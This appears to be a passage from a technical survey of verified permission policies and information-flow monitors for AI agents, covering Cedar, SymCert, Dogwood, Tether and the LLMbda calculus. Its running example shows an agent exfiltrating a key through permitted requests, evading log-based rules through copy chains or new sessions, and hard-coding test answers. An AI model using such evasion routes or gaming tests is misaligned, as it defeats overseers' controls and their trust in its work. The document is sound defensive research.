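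There is more agreement about a smaller role for proofs, as one layer of defence among several, since a proof cannot show that the specification fits the world. Moon and Varshney recommend running a verified framework inside a sandbox, together with testing and training methods that address what the model writes. Hatfield-Dodds supports verification as part of a portfolio and favours using AI to write verified software. Dickson expects continued benefits from verifying the code that runs power plants and other infrastructure. Tegmark is further from this consensus, since he wants the law to prohibit artificial general intelligence that lacks quantitative safety bounds, just as it prohibits medicines that lack them.

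Several layers help most when they fail for unrelated reasons. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that if two redundant components fail independently, each at most once in n cases, they fail together at most once in n² cases. With n = 1,000, that is one case in a million. The repair agent's layers are not independent, because the administrator will configure the sandbox, like the policy, to permit connections to packages.example. A request with the deployment key in its address therefore passes both layers, even if each enforces its rules perfectly.

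## Permission policies that judge one action at a time

An administrator could write most of the repair agent's rules in Cedar, an open-source policy language from Amazon Web Services (AWS) that comes with machine-checked theorems and an automatic analyser. *Cedar* (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024) defines the language and explains its restrictions. AWS designed Cedar for ordinary applications with many users, for example to decide who may open a shared document, and now also applies it to AI agents. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) announced a service in which a gateway intercepts an agent's tool calls and checks each one against Cedar policies. According to AWS, the gateway blocks every call by default. It can check only the traffic that goes through it, so an administrator who relies on it is making the effect-exclusivity assumption of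 Moon and Varshney.

### Requests, entities and rules

A Cedar request has four parts: the principal (who is asking), the action, the resource it acts on, and the context, a record of further facts such as the current time. Principals, actions and resources are entities, named objects such as `File::"/work/src/date.py"`. The application also supplies an entity store, which gives each entity's attributes and its ancestors in a hierarchy. A file can belong to a directory that belongs to another directory, but no entity may be its own ancestor. The expression `A in B` is true if A is B or if B is one of A's ancestors.

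A schema declares which types of entity exist and which actions apply to them:

```
entity Agent;
entity Dir  in [Dir];
entity File in [Dir];
action read  appliesTo { principal: [Agent], resource: [File] };
action write appliesTo { principal: [Agent], resource: [File] };
```

Two rules then cover the repair agent's files:

```
permit (
  principal == Agent::"repair",
  action in [Action::"read", Action::"write"],
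  resource in Dir::"/work"
);

forbid (
  principal,
  action == Action::"write",
  resource in Dir::"/work/tests"
);
```

The bare word `principal` in the second rule matches anyone. A rule can also end with a `when` or `unless` condition on attributes or context.

Cedar allows a request if it matches at least one permit rule and no forbid rule. A write to /work/src/date.py matches only the permit rule, so Cedar allows it. A write to /work/tests/test_date.py matches both rules, so Cedar denies it. A request to fetch a library matches neither, so Cedar denies it until somebody adds a permit rule for it.

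Swapping the first two lines of P made the tests writable, but the order of rules in Cedar makes no difference. A Cedar forbid stays in force whatever permits a colleague adds later, which also means that a permit cannot make an exception to it. AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* gives the example of a photo-sharing site where users may see their own photos and everyone may see image files that are not private. A developer splits this rule into a permit for owners, a permit for image files and a forbid for private photos. The new version locks owners out of their own private photos, although it looks equivalent to the original. The developer can fix it by deleting the forbid and adding `unless { resource.private }` to the permit for image files.

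Every decision also depends on the entity store. Suppose the gateway lists /work as an ancestor of test_date.py but leaves out /work/tests. The permit applies, the forbid doesn't, and Cedar allows the write. If the file is missing from the store, `in` is false for both rules and Cedar denies the write. According to the Cedar documentation, users are responsible for ensuring that their schema models their data correctly, and they should normalise input before asking for a decision. For the repair agent, normalising means resolving any ".." or symbolic link in a path.

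### Errors and the type checker

Suppose the schema gives files an optional yes-or-no attribute named `protected`, and an administrator writes:

```
forbid (principal, action == Action::"write", resource)
when { resource.protected };
```

If a file lacks the attribute, evaluating this rule causes an error, and Cedar ignores any rule that causes an error. Ignoring a permit rule can only remove access, but this is a forbid rule, so ignoring it lets the agent write to every file in /work without the attribute, unless another rule forbids it.

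Cedar's validator catches this mistake before the policy goes into use. It type-checks each rule against the schema and rejects this one because the rule reads an optional attribute without checking that the attribute exists. It accepts `resource has protected && resource.protected`, because when it checks the right side of `&&`, it assumes that the test on the left succeeded and the attribute exists. Cutler and colleagues call this recorded fact a capability.

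The accepted rule still leaves unmarked files writable because its condition is false for them. An administrator who wants the opposite default could forbid writes `unless { resource has editable && resource.editable }`. Both versions pass the type checker, which can't check whether a rule sets the default the administrator wants.

The validator checks a rule separately for each action and each combination of principal and resource types that the schema allows. Suppose the schema also has a `fetch` action whose resource is a `Host`. When the validator checks a rule about writes for this action, the rule's comparison becomes `Action::"fetch" == Action::"write"`. This is always false, so the validator gives it the type False instead of Bool and skips whatever follows the `&&`. Otherwise it would reject a sensible rule about files because hosts lack an attribute that files have. The validator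 also uses the type False to warn about rules that can never apply to any request.

### What the Lean proofs establish

The Cedar team wrote models of the evaluator, the authorizer (which combines the rules into a decision) and the validator in Lean. Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues (2024), in *How We Built Cedar*, list seven properties that they proved about these models:

1. If a request satisfies any forbid rule, Cedar denies it.
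2. If a request satisfies no permit rule, Cedar denies it.
3. If Cedar allows a request, the request satisfied some permit rule.
4. Neither the order of the rules nor duplicates among them affect the decision.
5. Evaluating only the rules that Cedar selects as relevant gives the same decision as evaluating all of them.
6. If the validator accepts a rule, evaluating the rule never causes a type error.
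7. Every Cedar function terminates.

The first three follow almost directly from the definition of a decision, and the third restates the second in reverse. They are useful mainly because an auditor can read them without reading the authorizer's code.

The fifth property matters for speed and for security. Cedar indexes each rule by the principal and resource named in its head. When the repair agent tries to write to test_date.py, Cedar looks up only the rules whose principal is this agent or anyone, and whose resource is this file, one of its ancestors, or any resource. It finds the forbid rule under "anyone" and /work/tests. If the index missed a forbid rule, Cedar could grant access that the full policy denies, and the theorem rules this out.

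Validation soundness, the sixth property, was by far the hardest to prove. Its proof is 4,686 lines long and took 18 person-days, according to AWS's *Lean Into Verified Software Development*. The proof assumes that the request and the entity store conform to the schema and that the store contains every entity the rule and the request refer to. While writing the validator's model and this proof, the team found four bugs, including an input on which the validator would have run forever. Torlak (2026), in *SymCert*, lists arithmetic overflow as another cause of errors. Overflow isn't a type error, so a forbid rule that does arithmetic could pass validation and still be ignored in a decision if the arithmetic overflows.

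Several independent proof checkers have also accepted the entire Lean development, which Lean's *Test "cedar"* exports in 15.9 million lines for a public comparison of checkers. All seven theorems are about the Lean models, but the engine that makes decisions in production is a separate Rust program, which the team compares with the models on millions of random inputs.

### Turning a question into a formula

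The seven theorems hold for every Cedar policy, good or bad, so they cannot show that the repair agent's policy protects its tests. The administrator wants to know whether any allowed request can write to a file under /work/tests. An SMT solver can settle this, even though there are infinitely many file names and directory trees and so too many requests to try individually.

Let p be the principal, r the file and A(r) the set of directories above r. Write w for the directory /work and t for /work/tests. For write actions, the two rules become

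```
allowed   =  p = Agent::"repair"  ∧  w ∈ A(r)  ∧  ¬(t ∈ A(r))
```

The first two conditions come from the permit and the last from the forbid. The solver then looks for values of p, r and A that satisfy

```
allowed  ∧  t ∈ A(r)
```

In the input format of the solver cvc5, the query looks like this:

```
(set-logic ALL)
(declare-datatype Agent ((Agent (agentId String))))
(declare-datatype Dir   ((Dir   (dirId   String))))
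(declare-datatype File  ((File  (fileId  String))))

(declare-const p Agent)
(declare-const r File)
(declare-fun A (File) (Set Dir))

(assert (= p (Agent "repair")))
(assert (set.member (Dir "/work") (A r)))
(assert (not (set.member (Dir "/work/tests") (A r))))   ; forbid rule
(assert (set.member (Dir "/work/tests") (A r)))         ; the question
(check-sat)
```

The last two assertions contradict each other, so the answer is "unsatisfiable" and no allowed request writes under /work/tests. If the administrator forgets the forbid rule, the line marked "forbid rule" disappears and the solver finds a counterexample:

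```
principal  =  Agent::"repair"
action     =  Action::"write"
resource   =  File::"/work/tests/test_date.py"
ancestors of the resource  =  { Dir::"/work", Dir::"/work/tests" }
```

A real solver would probably pick a stranger file name, since any string will do. It doesn't interpret names, and nothing in the formula puts /work/tests inside /work, so a positive result covers every possible directory tree, including absurd ones. The administrator should also check whether the policy allows any requests. If the permit rule were missing, the result of the query about the tests would still be "unsatisfiable", because the agent could do nothing.

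Some questions need facts about the hierarchy. The condition that /work is inside /work/tests and /work/tests is inside /work can never hold, but a solver that may choose any ancestor sets will make it true and raise a false alarm. One could add a formula stating that no directory is its own ancestor. However, "no directory" is a statement about infinitely many possible directories, and such quantified formulas can make the solver time out or return "unknown". Cutler and colleagues avoid this by noting that a policy can only look at finitely many entities, which they call its footprint. It is enough to state the constraints for those. With D(t) for the directories above t, two of the constraints for the repair agent are

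```
t ∉ D(t)                       (a directory is not above itself)
t ∈ A(r)  implies  D(t) ⊆ A(r) (whatever is above t is also above r)
```

This translation works because Cedar has no general loops and only rudimentary string matching, so every well-typed policy becomes a formula that the solver can always decide. Rego, a widely used policy language based on the logic language Datalog, can express more because it lets authors define recursive rules. But no algorithm can decide in general whether two Datalog programs are equivalent. In Cutler and colleagues' tests on three example applications, translating and answering a question about Cedar policies took 75 milliseconds on average.

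### Proving that the translation is right

The program that translates policies into formulas can also have bugs. Dropping a condition from a permit rule would make the analysis report requests that Cedar denies, and dropping one from a forbid rule could make it classify an unsafe policy as safe. Cutler and colleagues proved their translation correct on paper. Torlak's SymCert, also from AWS, is a Lean implementation with machine-checked proofs for the full language.

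SymCert first compiles each rule to a formula and combines the formulas in the same way that Cedar combines rules. It then adds the constraints for the footprint and calls the solver. If the solver finds a solution, SymCert converts it back into an ordinary Cedar request and entity store. The central theorem relates the compiled formula to Cedar's own semantics:

```
if    the request and entity store ε match the solver's solution I
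then  evaluating e on ε  =  evaluating the formula for e under I
```

Here e is any well-typed Cedar expression. The theorem covers errors, which the formula represents by a special value, so the analysis accounts for rules that Cedar ignores because they produce errors.

For a complete analysis, such as the question about the tests, Torlak proves soundness and completeness. Soundness means that when the analysis reports that a property holds, it holds for every well-formed request and entity store that fits the schema. Without soundness, the analysis could approve a policy with a hole in it. Completeness means that any counterexample the analysis reports is a well-formed input on which Cedar violates the property. Without completeness, an administrator could end up looking for holes that don't exist, and people tend to stop looking after a few false alarms.

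Completeness is harder to achieve than it sounds, because the solver's solution isn't a Cedar input. The solver treats A and D as functions on all possible files and directories, and it describes them by a table with a default value. With the forbid rule missing, it might return

```
A(f)  =  { /work, /work/tests, /home }   for every file f
D(d)  =  { /home }                       for every directory d
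```

This satisfies the constraints for /work and /work/tests, but it describes infinitely many entities and puts /home inside itself. The constraints did not prevent that, because /home is not in the footprint.

To repair such a solution, SymCert keeps the ancestors of the footprint entities and gives every other entity an empty set of ancestors. In the example, /home is now above the other two directories and has nothing above it. This cannot change the outcome, because evaluating the policy never uses the ancestors of anything outside the footprint. SymCert then builds a finite store from the entities that appear in the policy, the request or the remaining tables, which produces a counterexample that an administrator can run through Cedar.

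The finite store must contain every entity that anything in it refers to. Otherwise a rule could fail on a missing entity and be ignored, and Torlak notes that nearly every interesting property would then have a useless counterexample of this kind. The theorems therefore assume complete entity stores, and a gateway that sends incomplete ones can lead to decisions the analysis did not cover.

Torlak verified five analyses that an AWS service uses:

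| Analysis | What it establishes | Use for the repair agent |
|---|---|---|
| Denies all | The policy allows no request | Finds a missing permit |
| Allows all | The policy allows every request | Finds a permit with no restrictions |
| Implies | A second policy allows everything the first allows | Shows whether an edit removed access |
| Equivalent | Two policies allow the same requests | Checks a rewrite for readability |
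| Disjoint | No request is allowed by both policies | Protects the tests |

The administrator can use the last analysis to answer the question about the tests. They write a second policy that permits only writes under /work/tests, then check whether any request satisfies both policies.

Once SymCert was built, writing the five analyses took less than an hour and proving them correct took seven hours. Building SymCert took far longer, with 158 hours spent on the programs and 505 on the proofs, which are 21,747 lines long. Extending it to three later additions to Cedar took a few minutes, four days and eight days. On eight example applications, the median query took under 20 milliseconds to generate and under 40 to solve. The analysis found two problems in each of three applications, such as a rule that had no effect because another already covered it. The example applications have between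 2 and 15 rules and come from Cedar's own developers, so the times may not apply to a large company's policies.

The theorems assume that the solver is correct and do not cover the 566 lines of code that connect SymCert to it. The proofs are also about Lean programs, whereas the production service runs a Rust version, and random testing checks that the two agree. AWS therefore slightly overstates the guarantee in *Introducing Cedar Analysis* when it claims that the proofs ensure results that exactly match how policies behave in production.

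Zelkova, an older AWS tool for the permission language of its cloud services, handles about a billion such questions a day. Torlak describes it as sound but not complete, and it has no machine-checked proof like SymCert's. Solver-based policy analysis was therefore in heavy use before anyone had verified an analyser to this standard.

### Google's verifier for the Common Expression Language

The Common Expression Language (CEL) is Google's small language for writing policy conditions, such as the rules that decide which workloads a Kubernetes cluster accepts. Google's *Common Expressions For Portable Policy and Beyond* (2024) listed formal verification among the features of Cedar. Google's *Securing the agentic era* (August 2026) introduced a verifier for CEL, built on the solver Z3. Google built it because AI agents have begun to write policies, and an agent may write a policy that fits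 the existing tests but gets other cases wrong.

In Google's port-range example, an engineer believes that every request uses either a low port or a high one:

```
request.port > 1024 || request.port <= 80
```

The solver checks whether this is always true by searching for a port that makes it false, which means a port above 80 and at most 1024. It returns 81. Google's text describes the low range as "under 80", but the expression includes 80. The solver cannot determine which range the engineer meant.

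The tool can also compare two expressions. In one example, a policy allows ports 80 and 443 only in production, and an agent rewrites it as `is_prod && port == 80 || port == 443`. Because `&&` binds more tightly than `||` in CEL, the new version allows port 443 everywhere, and the tool reports a request for port 443 from outside production as the counterexample. For longer policies, an author states assumptions and a conclusion. For example, if a request has no approval and doesn't come from an administrator, the policy must return false.

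The verifier reports "Inconclusive" when a possible violation depends on a custom function it has no model of. It also limits how deeply it searches nested data, so a "Verified" result about such data presumably holds only up to that depth. Google claims that every reported violation is real, a property Torlak calls completeness, but its announcement describes the method without proving the claim. There is no published proof that "Verified" results are sound either. A counterexample is still useful because users can check it themselves, for instance by evaluating the expression on port 81, but they have to take a "Verified" result on trust.

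Language models also write Cedar policies. AWS offers a feature that turns English descriptions into Cedar, checks the result against the schema of the agent's tools and applies automated reasoning to it. *AutoCedar* (2026) measures how much such checks help. Its system gives a model the errors and counterexamples from Cedar's validator and symbolic compiler, and the model revises the policy until it meets a formal target. When given the targets for 221 tasks, the system met all of them. In a separate test of how well it captured what people wanted, its policy was equivalent to a reference policy in 89 per cent of 200 cases, compared with 66 per cent when the same model wrote the policy directly. In the remaining 11 per cent, the target was presumably wrong, which a solver cannot detect.

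### Two permitted actions

If the administrator adds permits for running programs and for fetching from packages.example, the Cedar policy has the same hole as P. The agent can read the deployment key and send it out in an address it fetches, even though Cedar decides both requests correctly.

No analysis of this policy would reveal the problem, because every formula above describes a single request. An analyst can use these formulas to check whether the policy allows any request to a forbidden host, but not whether the text of an address came from a file the agent read ten minutes earlier, since nothing in the request records where the text came from.

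The repair agent doesn't need the key, so a forbid rule on that one file would stop this route. That fails for an agent that needs both actions, such as one that reads customers' messages and looks things up on the web. The gateway could instead keep a flag, `context.secretRead`, and a Cedar rule could forbid fetching when the flag is true. Cedar's analysis would cover the rule, but it treats the flag as an input that may be true or false at any time, so it wouldn't check whether code outside the policy makes the gateway set the flag after every relevant read.

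AWS's *Temporal policies* describes Dogwood, a separate, Cedar-compatible language whose rules can refer to earlier events in a session. However, InfoQ (2026) reports that Cedar's automated analysis is not available for policies that use this feature.

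## Permission policies that depend on earlier actions

The repair agent can leak the deployment key in two steps, each of which Cedar permits on its own. To prevent this, the monitor has to store information about earlier steps, either as a log of past events or as labels on data. A log suits rules about order, such as "get approval before publishing", while labels suit rules about where data came from, which is the kind the deployment key needs.

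### A log of past events

Dogwood, the Cedar-compatible language from AWS, uses a log. For each tool call, the gateway records a request event when it authorises the call and a response event when the tool returns successfully. It records an error event when a policy denies the call or the tool fails. A rule can test these events in a `when temporal` block. If the key is in /work/deploy.key, this rule stops the repair agent from fetching anything once it has asked to read that file:

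```
forbid (principal, action == Action::"fetch", resource)
when temporal {
    formerly within 24h Action::"read"::request {
        eventResource: resource,
        input.path: "/work/deploy.key"
    }
};
```

In AWS's service, each tool is an action and the resource is the gateway, so the path is one of the tool's inputs. The condition `formerly within w E` is true at time t if the log contains an event that matches E and occurred no earlier than t − w. According to InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls*, the interpreter evaluates the condition against the log and stores the result in a field of the Cedar context, and Cedar then makes its decision as usual. The field works like the `context.secretRead` flag, but the interpreter computes it from the rule, so nobody has to write gateway code to set it.

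A condition can also compare an earlier event with the current request. AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* gives a rule that permits a bank transfer only if an earlier account lookup returned the same account number, so the agent cannot send money to a number it made up. Other operators count events, add up amounts, or require that nothing has happened since an approval.

The rule about the key has to use `request` rather than `response` because the gateway records a response shortly after the tool returns, so an agent that already has the key could send a fetch before the response appears in the log. InfoQ reports a similar problem with a spending limit of $5,000. If three transfers of $2,000 arrive at the same moment, a rule that adds up responses has nothing to count and allows all three, while a rule that adds up requests denies the third.

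Each log covers one session, and the caller supplies the session's identifier. AWS therefore warns that a limit on calls per session is not a security control against a caller who can start a new session. Similarly, if the agent saves the key to a notes file and a new session begins, the new log is empty and the rule permits fetching. The maximum window is 24 hours, so in longer sessions, actions older than that no longer count. Adding or changing a temporal policy ends open sessions because, according to AWS, their history no longer matches the rules.

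### What a log misses

Suppose the agent copies the key file to /work/notes.txt and reads the copy. The rule above doesn't apply, because the path it names never appears in a read. The administrator can add a rule that looks for a copy of the key file followed by a read of the copy, but two copies in a row need another rule. Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026), in *Tether*, work out how many patterns this takes. Dogwood has no recursion, so an author has to write out every link in the chain. With m tools that can copy data, covering chains of up to k copies takes

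m + m² + … + mᵏ

patterns. Four such tools and chains of up to three copies already need 84, and a chain of four copies escapes them all. AWS's service also limits each policy to three temporal operators.

A single broad rule could forbid uploading any file written after the agent read the key. This rule would cover chains of any length, but it would also block a status report that the agent copied from a public template.

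An event can contain only what the tool exposes. If the tool is a general shell, the event is the text of a command, which may not mention the files the command reads or writes. The shell in AWS's Strands Box sandbox records which files its built-in commands read and write. But Sistla and colleagues point out that even there, no event links a file a command read to a file it wrote, and an upload event gives the size of the message but not the file it came from. Whoever writes a rule has to guess these links from the order of events.

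### Labels that follow data

A monitor can avoid this reconstruction by updating a label on each file as data moves. Dorothy Denning proposed the mathematical basis in 1976. The labels form a lattice, meaning they have an order ⊑ and any two have a join ⊔, the lowest label at or above both. If Public ⊑ Secret, their join is Secret, so a file that combines public and secret text gets the label Secret. An information-flow policy restricts where data with a given label may go.

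Tether is a monitor of this kind for agents that run arbitrary shell commands. It runs each command in a disposable layer on top of the file system, traces the command's system calls and translates them into 11 kinds of abstract action, such as read, copy and upload. Tether then checks these actions against a policy written in Lean. If the policy allows them, Tether applies the command's changes to the real file system. Otherwise it discards them. A local proxy holds back network requests until the policy has allowed them.

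The monitor's state has three parts, S = ⟨T, P, σ⟩. T is the context label, which describes everything the agent has seen so far. P is the agent's privilege level, either User or Admin. The function σ assigns a label to each file or network host, with separate labels for its contents and for attributes such as its size. For file contents, the most important rules are:

```
action                new context label    new label on the target
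read r                T ⊔ σ(r)             no change
write r               T                    σ(r) ⊔ T
copy s to d           T                    σ(s) ⊔ loc(d)
upload s to a host    T                    no change
```

A write adds T to the file's label, because the agent may have composed the text from anything it has seen. A copy replaces the label on d because it overwrites the old contents, and loc(d) adds the location label of the directory that contains d. Copying does not change T, because it reveals nothing to the agent. Uploading does not change any of the state, so the policy has to check the labels before the upload.

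Sistla and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that may read a company's inventory, data/servers.csv, but must not send it out. The agent may upload harmless status reports to api.github.com. The inventory starts with the label Sensitive and every other file with Public. A simplified version of the upload rule is:

```
rule restrict_upload_exfil:
  on uploadNet(src, dest)
  if σ[src, content] ⊑ Public
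  then allow else deny
```

The agent runs three commands. It uploads scratch/report.txt, copies the inventory over scratch/report.txt, and uploads scratch/report.txt again.

| Command | Label on the report before | Decision | Label on the report after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upload the report | Public | Allow | Public |
| Copy the inventory over the report | Public | Allow | Sensitive |
| Upload the report | Sensitive | Deny | Sensitive |

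The first and last commands are identical, so Cedar would have to return the same decision for both. If the agent copies the inventory through a temporary file, each copy inherits the label and the rule still denies the upload. A report copied from a public template remains Public, so the agent can upload it.

For the repair agent, an administrator could label the key file Sensitive and forbid sending data to outside hosts once T reaches that level. After the agent reads the key, the policy denies every fetch, as the stricter rule for single runs did. But if a program copies the key file without printing anything, T stays Public and the agent can keep downloading libraries.

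Tether can raise false alarms. System calls show that a program read one file and then wrote another, but not whether the second file contains anything from the first, so Tether treats it as if it does. If the repair agent's test suite opens the key file and then prints its results, T rises to Sensitive even if the printout contains nothing from the key. None of the 11 actions lowers T, so the agent cannot install a library for the rest of the session. Sistla and colleagues say that an action that deliberately lowers a label would be easy to add, but their policy didn't need one.

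Someone must also assign the labels correctly at the start. In the policy the team tested, a file that matches no labelling rule defaults to Public, so a secret in an unexpected place gets no protection.

### Combining policies

A security team and a project team may each want to write part of a policy. Within one Tether policy, a matching deny overrides every allow, as in Cedar, and if no rule matches, the policy's own default applies. A policy can also include other policies. With `require`, an action goes ahead only if the included policy allows it too:

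```
Π(S, a)  =  local(S, a)  and  required₁(S, a)  and  required₂(S, a)  and …
```

With `grant`, the included policy can allow an action only when no local rule matches it and no required policy denies it. The security team can therefore publish its rules as a required policy, and nothing the project team adds can override them. Sistla and colleagues proved this in Lean for every lattice of labels. They also proved that the order of rules makes no difference and that a denied action leaves the labels and privilege level unchanged.

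### An invariant about labels

These theorems hold for every Tether policy, including useless ones, so the team also proved seven invariants about the policy they tested. It has 24 rules and uses pairs of labels. One component, written T.C for the context, is confidentiality, with the levels Public, Internal, Sensitive and Secret in rising order. The other is integrity, either Trusted or Untrusted. One invariant concerns secrets in the agent's context:

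```
for every initial state and every finite sequence of allowed actions,
if    T.C ⊑ Sensitive at the start
then  T.C ⊑ Sensitive at the end
```

The proof is an induction on the sequence, like the one for /work/tests, so it only has to show that each allowed action preserves T.C ⊑ Sensitive. Only reading a file or receiving data from the network changes T.

- If the agent reads r, the new label is T ⊔ σ(r). The policy allows the read only if the confidentiality of σ(r) is at most Sensitive. Both labels are then at or below Sensitive, and so is their join, because it is the lowest label above both.
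- If the agent receives data from a host, another rule puts the same condition on the host's label, and the same argument applies.
- Any other action leaves T as it was.

This part of the invariant covers only labels, so it could hold even if careless update rules let secrets leak. For example, if copying a Secret file produced a Public one, the agent could read the copy and T would stay low. The full invariant therefore also states that no data labelled Secret at the start ever flows into the agent's context, where "flows" is defined by tracking the data through the actions, regardless of labels. The induction hypothesis must then also include the fact that Secret data keeps a Secret label wherever the actions move it.

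A solver can decide every question about a single Cedar request, but there is no guarantee of an answer when a policy depends on earlier actions. The team asked a language model either to prove the invariant in Lean or to find a sequence of actions that breaks it, and the model may fail to do either.

All seven invariants are about abstract actions, so they apply to a real machine only if Tether translates system calls correctly. The team tested the translation by fuzzing but did not prove it correct.

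### Results on recorded runs

Sistla and colleagues replayed recorded coding-agent runs on tasks from MonitoringBenchHonest, which covers system administration, and LinuxArena, which covers software engineering on simulated production systems. The agent did only its assigned task in benign runs and also pursued a harmful side task in adversarial runs. The 24 rules stayed the same across tasks, but the team set the labels and the lists of permitted hosts and paths for each task based on its description.

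They compared Tether with the auto mode of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in which a language model reviews each command. They tested auto mode with its default rules alone, and again with Tether's policy and an explanation of the policy language added.

| Monitor | Adversarial runs blocked | Benign runs wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Tether | 344 of 344 (100%) | 74 of 1,590 (4.7%) |
| Auto mode, default rules | 315 of 344 (91.6%) | 155 of 1,590 (9.7%) |
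| Auto mode with Tether's policy | 307 of 344 (89.2%) | 55 of 1,590 (3.5%) |

The language model missed more adversarial runs with the policy than without it, because it did not apply the list of permitted hosts consistently. It also missed harmful behaviour inside scripts, which the command line doesn't show, and it could give different verdicts on the same run.

With the policy, auto mode's results depended heavily on the collection. On LinuxArena, it blocked 143 of 145 adversarial runs and wrongly blocked 1.7 per cent of benign ones, compared with 5.0 per cent for Tether. On MonitoringBenchHonest, it blocked only 164 of 199 adversarial runs and wrongly blocked 14.7 per cent of benign ones, compared with 2.3 per cent for Tether. Someone mainly concerned about interruptions might reasonably prefer auto mode with the policy for work like LinuxArena's.

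Tether raised 74 false alarms. Of these, 50 came from changes to protected system files that the task hadn't asked for, often during a package installation, and 7 came from connections to hosts the task hadn't declared. The team considers these 57 denials correct under the policy. The other 17 came from commands such as a recursive search, which opens every file it can reach, including secret ones.

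A false-alarm rate of 4.7 per cent would cause more trouble in ordinary use, where harmful runs are rare. If one run in 1,000 were harmful, Tether would block about 46 harmless runs for each harmful one, and people who see that many false alarms tend to start approving everything.

The 344 adversarial runs are also only some of those in the two collections, because the team counted only runs that they could replay from start to finish and in which every action ran in the foreground and had a meaning in Tether's model. Much of the rest involved databases or background processes. Tether can detect such activity and block it or ask the user, but it cannot follow data through it. The team tried a stricter policy that blocks this activity or asks the user about it, and by their count it could intercept a further 36.3 per cent of runs on MonitoringBenchHonest and 71.5 per cent on LinuxArena. However,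 intercepting a run is easier than judging it, and a policy that forbids all databases would stop a lot of legitimate work.

Another 28.2 per cent of runs on MonitoringBenchHonest and 22.1 per cent on LinuxArena require content inspection. (The paper appears to give all these percentages as shares of the runs outside the headline result.) In such a run, the agent might put harmful code into a file it has permission to edit. The repair agent does something similar when it hard-codes the answers the tests check for. Every label is correct and every action is permitted, so data-flow rules cannot distinguish the bad edit from a good one. A language-model reviewer might detect the bad edit, which is a reason to use both kinds of monitor.

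The other weakness is that the team developed the policy on the benchmarks' own runs. A language model proposed rules, and the team checked them against recorded runs and the invariants, then revised them until the policy stopped blocking too much. The results may therefore overstate how well the policy would work on new runs. On fresh runs, 344 successes out of 344 would put the miss rate below about 0.9 per cent at 95 per cent confidence, but that calculation isn't valid for runs that helped to shape the policy. The concern is smaller because the team did not use the harmful side tasks when setting labels for each task, and because 24 shared rules leave limited room for fitting individual runs. The false-alarm rate is probably less reliable than the miss rate, since it depends on long lists of exempt paths and new tasks will touch paths that nobody has listed. This weakness doesn't affect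 the seven invariants, which don't depend on how the team arrived at the policy.

### Noninterference

Tether's labels do not record everything that a secret can influence. Suppose a program reads the key and creates an empty file named `flag` only if the key starts with 7. If the file is missing, its absence reveals that the key does not start with 7, but Tether had no action to label. Sistla and colleagues accept this limit, which follows from monitoring one run at a time.

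The property that excludes such influence is noninterference, and it compares two runs. Choose a level m, and consider an observer who can see only data whose label is at or below m. Two starting states are indistinguishable at m, written s₁ ~m s₂, if they differ only in data the observer cannot see. For a program without randomness, noninterference means:

```
if    s₁ ~m s₂  and both runs finish
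then  result(s₁) ~m result(s₂)
```

When m = Public, this covers the earlier test, in which rerunning a session with a different deployment key must not change any request to the package server.

*AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) presents the LLMbda calculus, a small programming language for agents in which every program has this property. A program can send a message to a language model and receive a reply, fork the conversation and discard the fork, or clear the conversation. It can also run code that the model writes. Every value has a label, and the conversation's label covers everything the program has sent. A reply gets at least the conversation's label. This works like Tether's T, except that a program can have a secret or an untrusted document read in a fork without affecting the main conversation's label.

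To handle the missing file, the interpreter also keeps a label for the decisions that led to the current point in the program. Inside a branch that depends on the key, this label is Secret, and the interpreter stops the run if the program tries to add a message to a public conversation. It does this even if the message is harmless, because the message would be missing in the other branch, so its presence would reveal something about the key. Like the rule that refuses every fetch once the agent has read the key, this also stops some runs that would have leaked nothing.

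An observer who sees a run stop can infer that the program took the secret branch. The definition allows this leak because it compares only runs that finish, so it is called termination-insensitive. One stopped run reveals very little. But Garby and colleagues note that CaMeL, an earlier defence for agents, restarts stopped programs in an ordinary loop that its label tracking doesn't cover, so the small leaks can add up. Their own agent includes the retry loop in the labelled program.

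A language model's replies are random, so a starting state leads to a distribution over results. Let μ₁(x) and μ₂(x) be the probabilities that the observer sees result x from the two starting states. Each may add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the run stops early or never ends. The theorem states that μ₁ and μ₂ are compatible:

```
there is an ω such that, for every result x,
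    μ₁(x) ≤ ω(x)  and  μ₂(x) ≤ ω(x),
and the values of ω add up to at most 1
```

Suppose the agent can make one of two requests, A and B. With the first key, it makes A with probability 0.5 and B with probability 0.3, and the interpreter stops it otherwise. With the second key, it makes each with probability 0.5. These distributions are compatible because ω can be 0.5 for each request. If the probabilities were instead 0.7 and 0.3 for the first key and 0.3 and 0.7 for the second, ω would have to be at least 0.7 for each request, for a total of at least 1.4, so the theorem rules this case out. In general, the statistical distance between the two distributions is at most the average probability of not finishing, which is 0.1 in the compatible example.

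To prove the theorem, Garby and colleagues define a second evaluator for programs. When a computation's label rises above what the observer can see, this evaluator skips the computation and returns an empty placeholder. It gives the same distribution for both starting states because it never uses the data in which they differ. It also gives every visible result at least as much probability as the real evaluator does, since a skipped computation can't get stuck. Its distribution therefore serves as ω.

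The theorem covers every program in the language and does not assume that the model's replies are sensible or honest, but it assumes that each reply depends only on the current conversation. If a provider let its model draw on earlier conversations, clearing a conversation would not remove the secret's influence. The team also proved that their interpreter, the program that calls the model, produces the distribution the theorem describes.

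The guarantee is stronger than Tether's but covers less of a real machine. All data sources have to be inside the program, and the tools in the team's experiments were simulations written in the calculus. The guarantee would not cover the repair agent's existing test suite, whereas Tether can monitor any Linux program whose system calls it can trace.

### What an endorsement gives up

Strict noninterference also prevents useful work. Suppose a stranger's bug report names a library that the repair agent should install. The report is untrusted, so the name is too, and an install tool that accepts only trusted names will reject it. The program needs an explicit way to accept this one value.

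The calculus has a construct for this, `endorse`. A label in it has an integrity part and a confidentiality part. Endorsing a value v with label l produces the same value with a new label:

```
label of (endorse l v)  =  pc ⊔ ⟨ integrity of l,  confidentiality of v ⟩
```

Here pc is the label for the decisions that led to this point. With l = Trusted, an untrusted name becomes trusted, provided that the decision to endorse it didn't depend on untrusted data. The confidentiality part of the name's label stays the same, so if the name came from a conversation that also contained the deployment key, it remains Secret, and a check before the network request can still block the request.

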